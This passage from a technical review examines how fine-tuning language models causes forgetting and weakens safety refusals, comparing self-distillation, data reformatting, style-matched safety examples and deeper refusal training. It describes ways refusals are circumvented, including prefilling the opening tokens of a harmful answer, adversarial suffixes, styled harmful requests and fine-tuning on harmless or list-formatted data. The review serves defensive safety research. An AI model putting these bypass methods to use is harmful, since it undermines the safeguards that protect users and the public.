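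When Wang and colleagues removed the familiarity term from the reward, general ability dropped from 43.2% to 39.4%, slightly below the result for self-distillation fine-tuning. This is some of the most direct support for the distribution gap hypothesis, because the same rewriter with the same correctness check protects general ability less when it isn't rewarded for low perplexity.

RAFT's results are harder to attribute to a single cause. In three of its subject areas, Li and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on the merged answers with the ordinary loss. Average accuracy on the target subjects rose from 11.4% to 12.8%, and the full method brought it to 17.0%. The new data account for about a quarter of the gain, and the additional loss for the rest. Because a different model wrote the merged answers, even that quarter may come from better answers rather than more familiar ones. In the same study,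 self-distillation fine-tuning alone did no better on average than ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-3.2-3B. It scored 14.5% on the target subjects and 36.1% on MS-Bench, compared with 15.1% and 36.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation's early success on Llama 2 therefore doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

### Does familiarity at the start prevent forgetting?

If unfamiliar answers cause forgetting, a model trained on its own answers should forget very little. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Retaining by Doing* with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. They compared training on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, training on correct answers the model itself had written beforehand, and reinforcement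 learning, in which the model wrote new answers throughout training.

Training on the model's own earlier answers still caused substantial forgetting. Performance on other tasks dropped much more than with reinforcement learning for a similar gain on the target task. On instruction following, training on the larger model's answers caused more forgetting than training on the model's own, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also improved performance on the target task more. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the gain on the target task was smaller even after more rounds of training.

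Forgetting fell considerably when Chen and colleagues had the model write a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. A fixed dataset matches the model only until the first update, because training changes the model but not the answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning and its successors rely on such fixed datasets, except in RAFT's additional loss.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning learns from samples of the target distribution, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model. Chen and colleagues show the effect of this difference in a toy model with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Learning from target samples drew probability away from the old peak, reducing its overlap with the ideal by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning from the model's own samples mostly moved the new peak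 and left the old one alone. When the toy model had only one peak, however, learning from its own samples caused slightly more forgetting than learning from target samples (0.70 against 0.64).

*RL's Razor* (2025) measures how far a model has moved by the end of training using the KL divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to the same text. The divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. In a small image-recognition experiment, the results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve of forgetting against divergence. Rewriting can reduce this divergence by starting from more familiar answers, but it doesn't control it directly.

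*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, also called self-distillation fine-tuning. It doesn't produce a rewritten dataset. Instead, the model writes new answers throughout training. The method uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is also given an expert's demonstration, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its own answer towards the teacher's.

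One of their measurements shows that a model can use a reference answer while staying fairly close to its usual way of writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests unaided and for all of them when shown a demonstration. Its outputs with the demonstration had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from its unaided outputs, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. When the researchers taught one model three skills in turn, their method preserved the earlier skills and ordinary fine-tuning did not.

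### What the theory assumes

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) use a simplified model of reasoning to prove that, under certain conditions, this newer kind of self-distillation avoids forgetting and ordinary fine-tuning does not. They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of states grouped into clusters, where steps within a cluster are easy and steps between clusters are difficult. To solve a task, the model must reach the right final cluster.

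Ordinary fine-tuning in this setting changes the model's choice at every step of a demonstrated path. Self-distillation gives the teacher a hint that names only the difficult steps, so the update changes the model's choices at those steps and leaves the easy ones, which many tasks share, unchanged.

Let K be the number of clusters, M the largest number of useful exits from any cluster, and ε the approximate chance that the original model leaves a cluster by a wrong exit. After any amount of later training on other tasks, the chance of solving an earlier task under self-distillation is at least

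$$1 - O(KM\varepsilon) - (\text{a term that shrinks with training on that task})$$

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such lower bound. If an old task has ten equally likely correct paths and six of them conflict with the new task, fine-tuning pushes the probability of those six toward zero, so the model keeps at most about 40% of its earlier success rate on the old task.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Tasks with overlapping inputs may conflict only on easy steps, and the hints must be correct. The original model must already find the useful exits reliably and give every difficult step some small probability, which in effect means it has most of the knowledge it needs.

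Qwen3-1.7B learned algebra and then probability, and it kept its algebra under self-distillation but not under ordinary fine-tuning. This result fits the theory, but the experimental design accounts for part of it. The hints changed the teacher only at states where the student had gone wrong, and the researchers capped the difference between the hinted and unhinted teacher at 0.1 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning had no comparable limit.

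The guarantee doesn't cover rewritten datasets, because a model trained on a rewritten answer still learns from every token of a fixed text, which in this theory causes forgetting. Uemura and Suzuki explain retention by where the updates fall, whereas under the distribution gap hypothesis it depends on their size. Both explanations could be true, but the proof doesn't support the one based on size.

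### Where rewriting fails

In self-rewriting, the model is still learning the task, so some of its rewrites will be wrong. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 53% to 69% of rewrites from self-distillation fine-tuning passed the correctness test, depending on the model, compared with 60% to 77% of those from the trained rewriter. Answers whose rewrites failed kept their original wording, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Mind the Gap*, the expert solutions that stayed in the dataset were the least familiar of all, with an average log-probability of −296 for Qwen and −388 for Llama. Rewriting therefore leaves unchanged the answers that differ most from what the model would write itself.

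Checks can also pass bad answers. Comparing only final results misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right result, and nobody has compared DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments of the reasoning with human judgments. Open-ended answers have no final result to extract. RAFT's similarity filter can check these answers, but it can give a high similarity score to two sentences that differ only by the word "not".

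Rewriting is more limited when an answer contains facts the model hasn't learned. For example, a model whose knowledge cutoff precedes a 2025 earthquake might be trained on an answer that lists the affected regions. Rewording can make the rest of the answer more familiar, but the place names remain unlikely because the model hasn't learned which regions were affected. A rewriter could make the whole answer likely only by leaving those names out. The gradients for the names stay close to −1, which is necessary because those tokens carry the new information.

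Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model got 52.6% of tool requests right before training, 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.1% after self-distillation. Self-distillation didn't change its average on five general benchmarks, so measuring retention alone would have missed the drop. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student's early answers are often wrong, and that a teacher's probabilities over a wrong answer are a poor guide.

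Their own method keeps the expert's wording. At each token of the reference answer, the student learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that has seen the whole answer, so plausible alternatives keep some probability. The method reached 67.0% on the same task, and its general average was 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that some of the damage comes from treating every other token as wrong, and that softer targets can reduce it without rewriting.

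A model that rewrites its own training data also keeps its mistakes. If it has learned the wrong meaning of a term, it may repeat the error in an explanation that still reaches the right result, and then train on it. The KMε term in the theory corresponds to this problem. Self-distillation leaves the easy steps unchanged, including those the original model gets wrong, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can correct them.

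### Less forgetting is not a safety result

Of the rewriting methods here, only the original self-distillation fine-tuning has separately reported attack success rates. The main results for *Mind the Gap*, the trained rewriter and RAFT include no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on tasks that included two safety datasets, but they averaged the drop across these, mathematics and other abilities, so a small average drop doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

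A method can preserve a model's general ability and still weaken its refusals. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on rewritten GSM8K answers, its win rate in chat held steady, at 66.0% before and 66.7% after, but its attack success rate on plain requests rose from 0.2% to 12.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened refusals while leaving general knowledge almost intact. A model can lose the few opening tokens that begin a refusal without its score on exam questions changing, so researchers have to test separately whether answers with low perplexity help to preserve refusals.

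## How the layout of harmless data affects refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and He and colleagues found the same with Llama-2-7B-Chat and two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They first used keywords to remove harmful entries and answers containing refusal phrases. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 0% on their 520 harmful requests. Fine-tuning for one pass raised the rate to 34.6% with Alpaca and 44.8% with Dolly.

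Every answer in a harmless dataset does what its prompt asks, so nothing in the training reinforces refusals. This would probably weaken refusals somewhat whatever the layout of the answers, but the layout also affects how much they weaken. Two experiments with lists had opposite results. The attack success rate more than quadrupled when He and colleagues turned 100 answers into lists, but it fell in 17 of 18 comparisons when Li and colleagues, in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, had whole datasets rewritten as itemised Markdown.

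### A hundred answers turned into lists

He et al. trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs on 100 random examples from Alpaca. Over five runs, the attack success rate on 520 requests averaged 13.0% with the original answers and 55.5% with the same answers turned into lists. The standard deviations between runs were 8.6 and 5.4 points respectively, far smaller than the gap.

The rewriting was crude. In one published example, it put "1." before the first word of a persuasive essay about voting and changed nothing else. In another, it numbered each country in an answer listing the members of the United Nations and left the opening sentences as they were. Neither example changes the wording or adds facts, so this experiment isolates the effect of layout much better than ReAlign does. However, it tests bad layout, since numbering a single essay serves no purpose, and a model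 trained on such data may learn to begin answers with "1." whether or not the prompt calls for a list.

Alpaca also contains prompts that ask for a list. Training on 100 of those gave 39.4%, well above the random examples but 16 points below the artificial lists. Some of the answers to these prompts aren't laid out as lists. One gives nineteen adjectives separated by commas, and another names five American states in a sentence. Training on 100 mathematics examples gave 56.3%, although the published ones are mostly single lines such as "The maximum value is 25."

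If one-line sums weaken refusals as much as numbered answers do, the numbered layout can't be the whole cause. Many of these examples also start the answer at once, without a greeting or any comment on the question. He et al. conjecture that such data shift the model's opening words from an apology towards something like "1. The first step is". They didn't test this, but it fits other evidence that the first few tokens of a response largely determine whether the model refuses.

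The loss of safety can be large compared with the gain in accuracy. After fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems, the model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 18.4% to 21.0%, while its attack success rate rose from 0% to 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points across runs.

### Whole datasets rewritten as Markdown

Li and colleagues started with CRAFTSG, a dataset of 26,346 questions about Singapore with answers by GPT-4, most of them in itemised Markdown. After training on it, three safety-trained models had attack success rates close to or below their starting values, except that Mistral's rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 21.7%. The researchers suspected that the layout of the answers had kept the rates from rising much, so they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answers in three other datasets, using three CRAFTSG answers as examples.

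They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs, once on the original answers and once on the rewritten ones. The safety test had 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 adversarial ones, strengthened with known attack techniques. In the table, each arrow goes from the attack success rate with the original answers to the rate with the rewritten ones.

| Training data | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, adversarial | Mistral, plain | Mistral, adversarial | Qwen2, plain | Qwen2, adversarial |
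|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 93.8 | 4.1 | 86.5 |
| Medical questions | 15.3 → 4.5 | 95.8 → 70.3 | 41.2 → 37.7 | 98.0 → 87.6 | 11.1 → 6.3 | 88.1 → 76.5 |
| Python code | 4.3 → 2.7 | 73.4 → 36.7 | 29.8 → 21.3 | 99.2 → 94.4 | 3.2 → 5.7 | 90.8 → 83.7 |
| OpenPlatypus | 3.7 → 1.5 | 57.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 12.2 | 98.2 → 91.4 | 5.6 → 5.3 | 87.8 → 64.8 |

Qwen2 trained on Python code is the only exception, and only on plain requests. Each test has 5,000 questions, so the choice of questions could account for a difference of about two points at most, and most of the differences are much larger. The paper reports one result for each condition, so variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller differences.

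Even when reformatting the data makes fine-tuning safer, the model can still end up less safe than it was before fine-tuning. In eight of the 18 comparisons, the model trained on reformatted answers complied with more harmful requests than it had originally. Llama-3's adversarial rate rose from 36.7% to 70.3% after fine-tuning on the reformatted medical data.

The rewriter also added content. One original medical answer is a single sentence naming four subtypes of one lung cancer. The rewritten version adds a title, a figure for how common the cancer is, and comments on the prognosis for each subtype. Some Python answers gained documentation and error handling. The experiment therefore compares short answers with fuller, itemised ones written by a safety-trained model, so layout is not the only difference between them.

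### Identity statements and assigned roles

If itemised Markdown protects refusals, removing it should weaken them. Li and colleagues tested this by using the same rewriter to merge the lists in CRAFTSG into plain paragraphs. They then made a further version without statements such as "as an AI" or "my last update", and one that also gave the model a role in the prompt. Each cell shows the attack success rate on plain requests, then on adversarial ones.

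| Version of CRAFTSG | Llama-3, % | Mistral, % | Qwen2, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in Markdown | 4.1 / 29.0 | 21.7 / 92.8 | 4.4 / 79.3 |
| Markdown removed | 3.1 / 33.5 | 24.0 / 91.6 | 4.3 / 75.0 |
| Markdown and identity statements removed | 39.3 / 90.4 | 38.0 / 94.0 | 5.8 / 83.2 |
| Both removed, with a tourist-guide role in the prompt | 64.2 / 96.4 | 32.8 / 94.7 | 6.4 / 89.7 |

Removing the Markdown made little difference. Four of the six rates fell, two rose, and none changed by more than five percentage points. Removing the identity statements raised Llama-3's rate on plain requests from 3.1% to 39.3%, even though only about 15% of the answers had contained such statements. Li and colleagues call the statements' protective effect identity calibration. In their view, answers that describe the speaker as a language model strengthen both the identity the model learned in safety training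 and its refusals.

Another explanation, at least as likely, is that deleting the identity statements also deleted practice at declining. GPT-4 wrote these statements when asked about recent events, and it usually followed them with a partial refusal, such as an apology that it couldn't provide current information, before giving a general answer. Roughly one in seven training answers therefore gave the model some practice at declining. An experimenter could test the two explanations separately by keeping "as an AI" and removing "I can't", or the reverse.

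The table also has no version that keeps the Markdown but drops the identity statements, so it is unknown whether the layout would have protected the models without those statements.

Roles affected the three models differently. Telling the model that it was a tourist guide raised Llama-3's rate on plain requests from 39.3% to 64.2% but lowered Mistral's from 38.0% to 32.8%. In the medical dataset, every prompt said "you are a medical professional". With the reformatted answers, removing this line lowered Llama-3's adversarial rate from 70.3% to 45.7% but changed the other two models' by less than half a point. Removing the line also moved the question to a different field, which switched the prompt template and may have contributed. Even without the role, the reformatted medical answers gave lower rates than the originals in all six comparisons.

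### Is familiar text safer text?

Li and colleagues attribute their results to the models' familiarity with the layout. Developers of open models often train them on text from a few large chatbots, which tend to write in itemised Markdown, so answers in that layout are close to what the models would write anyway. This explanation applies the distribution gap hypothesis to safety.

Some of the loss figures support the hypothesis. Reformatting the medical answers lowered Llama-3's final training loss from 1.23 to 0.55, and stripping the Markdown from CRAFTSG raised it from 0.97 to 1.15. But the stripped CRAFTSG was about as safe as the original. Deleting the identity statements then raised the loss only from 1.15 to 1.17, while the attack success rate on plain requests rose about thirteenfold. Comparisons between datasets don't support the hypothesis either. The original OpenPlatypus answers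 had a loss of 0.51, about half that of CRAFTSG, yet training on them gave Llama-3 an attack success rate of 57.3% on adversarial requests, compared with 29.0% for CRAFTSG.

An average over all tokens may be the wrong measure, because an apology takes up only a few tokens of a long answer. Deleting it barely changes the average, but those tokens may be the ones that matter for refusals.

### Reward models often prefer the original answers

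A developer with two versions of each answer might use a reward model to choose between them. Li and colleagues scored the original and reformatted answers with five open reward models, in the three datasets where reformatting had mostly improved safety. In 11 of the 15 combinations of reward model and dataset, the reformatted answer scored lower more often than higher. The reward models disagreed widely on Python code, where URM scored the reformatted answer higher in 8.4% of cases and InternLM2 in 96.6%.

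Of the five reward models, InternLM2 had scores that best matched the safety results, although it ranked lowest on RewardBench, a standard test of such models. The researchers conclude that reward models are unreliable and suspect that the higher-ranked ones have overfitted to RewardBench.

The low scores don't establish that, because a reward model estimates how good an answer is for its prompt, not how training on the answer will affect refusals. Some of the rewrites deserved a low score. In the case where the rewriter worked out the result of some code instead of restructuring it, one reward model correctly scored the original (20.9) above the rewrite (−5.9).

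The scores were also more useful within a single version of the data. Llama-3 was safer when Li and colleagues trained it on the 4,000 highest-scoring medical answers than on the 4,000 lowest-scoring ones, whichever of the five reward models they used for scoring. But a developer who used reward models to choose between the two versions would often reject the one that preserves refusals better.

### Requests in the same style as the training data

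The style of the harmful request also matters. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its subject, removing style phrases such as "Create a list of". They tested both versions on 36 instruction-tuned models, the newest from early 2025. In 32 of the models, the attack success rate was higher when the request kept its style phrase.

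Style may not explain all of this difference. A bare noun phrase isn't a request, so a model can respond with a harmless definition, which counts as a failed attack even if the model would have complied with a clear request. In some published examples, the shortening also removed details that made the request more specific. A smaller experiment avoids this loss of detail by adding six style phrases to 50 harmful subjects. Asking for a list raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 points on average across the 36 models, compared with 10.2 for a poem and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. So asking for a list adds little risk by itself when a model hasn't been fine-tuned further.

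Fine-tuning changes that. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless Alpaca prompts and reduced them to their subjects in the same way. They added a request for a list or a poem at the start or end, and had GPT-4o answer each version. Both the prompts and the answers are new, so this is not strictly reformatting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set and tested each resulting model on harmful requests in every style.

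All the sets weakened refusals to some extent. List data weakened them most overall, including on requests in other styles, which agrees with He and colleagues. Data with varied styles weakened them least. The attack success rate rose most sharply when the harmful request had the same style as the training prompts, and mixing in prompts without a style phrase reduced this effect. Whether the style phrase came first or last made little difference.

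After list training, harmful requests that asked for a list in different wording also succeeded much more often, so the model had learned more than a fixed string of words. The rise was considerably smaller when the requests shared only the opening word "Create" with the training prompts, and not their style.

With larger training sets of 10,000 examples, the effect doesn't always stay within one style. After training on news stories, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate rose by 34.2 points on requests for news stories but by less than one point on the benchmarks' original requests. After training on legal documents, it rose by 56.7 points on requests in the matching style and by 52.3 points on the original requests. A developer who tests only ordinary harmful questions would therefore miss nearly all the damage from the news stories but see most of the damage from the legal documents.

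Xiao and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in existing models. Models that gave more attention weight to style phrases than to harmful subjects tended to show a larger gap between the two versions of a request (rank correlation 0.456). The OLMo models have public training data, and the style phrases that helped an attack succeed were more common in their instruction data. Both findings are correlations, and researchers disagree about how much attention weights reveal about a model's behaviour.

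### Safety examples in the matching style

If a model learns to associate a style with harmless requests, one remedy is to train it to refuse harmful requests written in the same style. In their version, SafeStyle, Xiao and colleagues take 50 safety examples from an existing collection and rewrite the requests in the style of the training data. For a dataset with a single style, such as legal documents, each harmful request asks for a legal document. For a mixed dataset, they use GPT-4o to extract the style phrases, select ten frequent two-word sequences from those phrases, and have GPT-4o add one or more to each of the 50 requests. They then fine-tune the model as usual, with the safety examples mixed into the training data.

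Eiras and colleagues (2025) had proposed a related method, which paraphrases safety data to resemble the user's own data. Xiao and colleagues included it in their comparison, along with the same safety examples unmodified. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate relative to the model before fine-tuning. For lists, poems and legal documents, the test requests match the training style. The last three rows use the benchmarks' original requests.

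| Model and training data | No safety examples | Unchanged safety examples | Paraphrased | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | +43.6 | −6.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | +14.8 | −0.6 |
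| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | +3.4 | −1.8 |

Matching the style matters a lot for poems and legal documents. For lists, and for Llama-3.1 trained on Dolly, unchanged safety examples did nearly as well, so most of the benefit in those cases comes from having any refusals in the training data. Paraphrasing the examples did about as well as leaving them unchanged in every case, but the developers of a competing method ran this comparison, so it may understate how well paraphrasing can work.

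Across three models, six styles and two mixed datasets, SafeStyle had the lowest attack success rate of the seven options in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Gemma trained on code-style answers, where adding a safety prompt only at test time did slightly better. SafeStyle's win rate on AlpacaEval, a measure of usefulness, was similar to those of the other methods. In a separate test on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, training without any defence raised the attack success rate by only 6.3 points for news stories and 1.3 for legal documents, so there was little damage for SafeStyle to prevent.

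Fifty safety examples won't always be enough. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added safety examples without matching their style to Alpaca's. On adversarial questions, the attack success rate was 50.7% with 50 random safety examples, 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000. Selecting the examples also lowered the rate. With 150 examples, it was 27.4% when they were random and 20.4% when they all showed a refusal of a harmful request and were spread evenly over types of harm. The paper calls the model only "LLaMA 2 7B", so it may have been the base model, with few refusals to preserve. That would explain why it needed more examples than the models that Xiao and colleagues used.

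Pham and colleagues found that adding too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless questions. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure this for SafeStyle. It would be worth testing, especially with harmless requests in the training style, because a model trained on many harmful requests for legal documents might start to refuse ordinary ones.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

The studies by He et al. and Li et al. used different models, data, training methods, tests and judges. These differences alone don't explain why the results conflict, because each study compared original and reformatted answers under the same conditions. An explanation would have to identify something that reverses the effect of layout.

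The number of examples might explain why the results differ. According to the published settings, He and colleagues made 25 updates to the model's weights, while Li and colleagues trained for roughly 800 to 1,200 and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Perhaps a few updates teach only how answers begin, while longer training teaches a whole style that the model associates with its usual behaviour. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still became 28 points easier to attack after training on 10,000 list examples, which counts against this explanation. Nobody has repeated the experiment with numbered answers on a full dataset.

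The studies also differ in their training settings. Li and colleagues used LoRA, while both studies in which lists did harm updated all the weights. The original medical answers weakened refusals even with LoRA, so LoRA doesn't prevent the damage. It also seems unlikely to reverse the effect of a rewrite, since self-distillation helped preserve refusals with both LoRA and full training. Batch size may matter more. When He and colleagues trained on 100 mathematics examples selected for their effect on safety, batches of 10 or 20 did much more damage than batches of 50. They didn't vary the batch size for the reformatted lists, so its role in the conflicting results is untested.

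The rewriter is a more plausible explanation for the safety benefit than the list layout. Li and colleagues used a safety-trained model that produced full, careful answers, whereas He and colleagues inserted numbers into existing text. Self-distillation also helped, although it had no target layout. In the CRAFTSG experiments, models stayed about as safe when the same rewriter removed the Markdown. If the rewriter is the explanation, the benefit in Li and colleagues' experiment came from its wording or added content rather than the lists. But a safety-trained writer isn't sufficient, because GPT-4o wrote the list answers for Xiao and colleagues, and those answers still weakened refusals.

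The way an answer opens might explain that. The three CRAFTSG answers that the rewriter imitated all begin with a sentence or two of introduction, and many of its rewrites begin with an introduction or a title. The numbered essay begins with "1.", where a refusal would begin with "I'm sorry". This would also explain why one-line mathematics answers are harmful even though they aren't lists. The explanation is untested, and some of the OpenPlatypus rewrites do begin with "1.", so the two datasets differ here only in degree.

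A match between the training answers and the test requests could have enlarged the effect that He and colleagues found. Several of their published test requests ask for step-by-step instructions or an outline of steps, and a model that has just learned to write lists is well prepared to answer those. But they changed only the training answers, and the prompts didn't ask for lists, so this isn't the match that Xiao and colleagues studied. It also wouldn't explain why Markdown lists made Li and colleagues' models safer. Sorting the 520 requests by whether they ask for steps, and comparing the rise in each group, would test this explanation without any new training.

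A direct test would train separate copies of one model on different versions of the same answers: the originals, the originals with numbers inserted, the numbered version with an introductory sentence, a rewrite in Markdown, and a rewrite in plain paragraphs by the same rewriter. It would use training sets of 100 and 20,000 examples, and test each copy on harmful requests that ask for lists and on others that don't. If the rewrite in plain paragraphs preserved refusals as well as the one in Markdown, layout would not explain the improvement that Li and colleagues reported. If the introductory sentence removed most of the damage caused by the numbered answers, the cause would be how the answers begin.

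## Replacing fixed refusals with answers that address the request

Many safety datasets answer every harmful request with much the same sentence. Suppose a user asks how to counterfeit banknotes. A fixed refusal would be:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.

A refusal with reasons might be:

> I can't help with counterfeiting money. It's a serious crime, and whoever ends up with a forged note bears the loss.

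A safe answer that redirects the user might be:

> Counterfeiting money is a serious crime, and whoever ends up with a forged note bears the loss. Most central banks publish guides to the security features of their notes, which you can use to check whether a note you were given is genuine.

The two longer answers are grounded refusals because they make sense only as replies to this request, whereas the fixed refusal would also fit a question about burglary. Replacing the fixed refusal with a grounded one keeps the decision to withhold the harmful help but adds new reasons, so it is not strictly reformatting. The same was true of the three-digit solution with added reasoning. A keyword search for refusal phrases would count the redirecting answer as a successful attack.

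Grounded refusals might survive later fine-tuning better than fixed ones, and they might make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Researchers have mostly tested these two possible benefits in separate experiments.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words of an answer, because a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

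The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is fragile:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this close to zero by making the first token h₁ very unlikely and leaving the second factor unchanged. If an attacker supplies the first token, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before training. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response in 42.1% of cases when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

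Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by changing the same few tokens. When the researchers trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the start of the answers, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. They suspect that early tokens also matter when training on harmless data weakens refusals, which would be consistent with the damage done by training on numbered and one-line answers.

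To fix this, they train the model on examples that contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In half of the examples k is zero, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The harmful text often breaks off mid-sentence, which is one reason such examples would not appear in ordinary safety data.

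Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, together with harmless Alpaca prompts that the model had answered itself. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Adversarial suffixes, which work by making an agreeable opening more likely, succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

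They also tried keeping the same data but changing the loss so that training could hardly alter the probabilities of the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the changed loss, and the summaries were nearly as good. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter, because the training data were the same. On GSM8K, however, the restriction reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, although ordinary fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate to only 3.3%.

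Other training methods can also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, into stages. Averaged over three models, a measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training.

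### Are fixed refusals isolated patterns?

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose that this fragility comes from the text of the refusal. A fixed refusal, they suggest, is an isolated pattern, unlike what the model would otherwise write and almost independent of what the user asked, so it should be easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Their proposal applies the distribution gap hypothesis to refusals and adds that a safe answer should depend on the request.

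Refusals are repetitive. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests with "I cannot provide information". Among answers to 1,000 harmless requests, the most common five-word opening accounted for only about 1%.

If a model learns a refusal as an isolated string, it should learn any other fixed sentence in the same way. The researchers therefore trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence that was fluent but unrelated, or a safe response written for each request. Models trained on either fixed sentence reproduced it almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on harmful requests they had not seen. Outputs matched the training answers much less closely throughout training when those answers were written for each request.

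That last result was inevitable, because no model can predict the exact wording of an explanation it has never seen. The useful result is that the model learned the refusal as readily as the unrelated sentence, which suggests that it can learn a fixed refusal without learning anything about why the request is harmful. This doesn't show that the model would forget the two sentences equally fast.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on each kind of answer would change the weights of Llama-3-8B's output layer. The cosine in the table compares the direction of each change with the direction of the change produced by the fixed refusal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

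| Training answer | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Response written for the request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The gradient for the fixed refusal is eight times as large as the gradient for a response to the particular request. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the measurement used a single batch of four requests, and length could explain much of the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first five tokens of any safe answer together add 30 to the loss and every later token adds 1. A refusal of 10 tokens then has an average loss of 35/10 = 3.5, and an explanation of 150 tokens has an average of 175/150 ≈ 1.2. The opening adds the same loss to both, but the longer answer averages it over more tokens. The fixed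 refusal with an explanation also fits this account, because its gradient is less than half that of the short refusal even though it is the same for every request.

### Safety after a second round of training

The NEST method (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets) replaces fixed refusals with explanations of the harm. An instruction-tuned model writes these explanations when asked to analyse how and why each request is harmful. In the data for Llama-3-8B, the explanations average 117 words, and only 0.2% open with a standard refusal phrase.

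In the first stage of training, three base models learned from 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful instructions came with fixed refusals, the instruction-tuned model's usual answers, or NEST's explanations. In the second stage, each model trained on 10,000 more harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench after each stage, averaged over three runs. An attack counted as successful if a model judge scored the response 3 or higher on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

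| Base model | Safety answers | After safety training, % | After harmless training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.26 | 74.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual answers | 46.51 | 63.77 |
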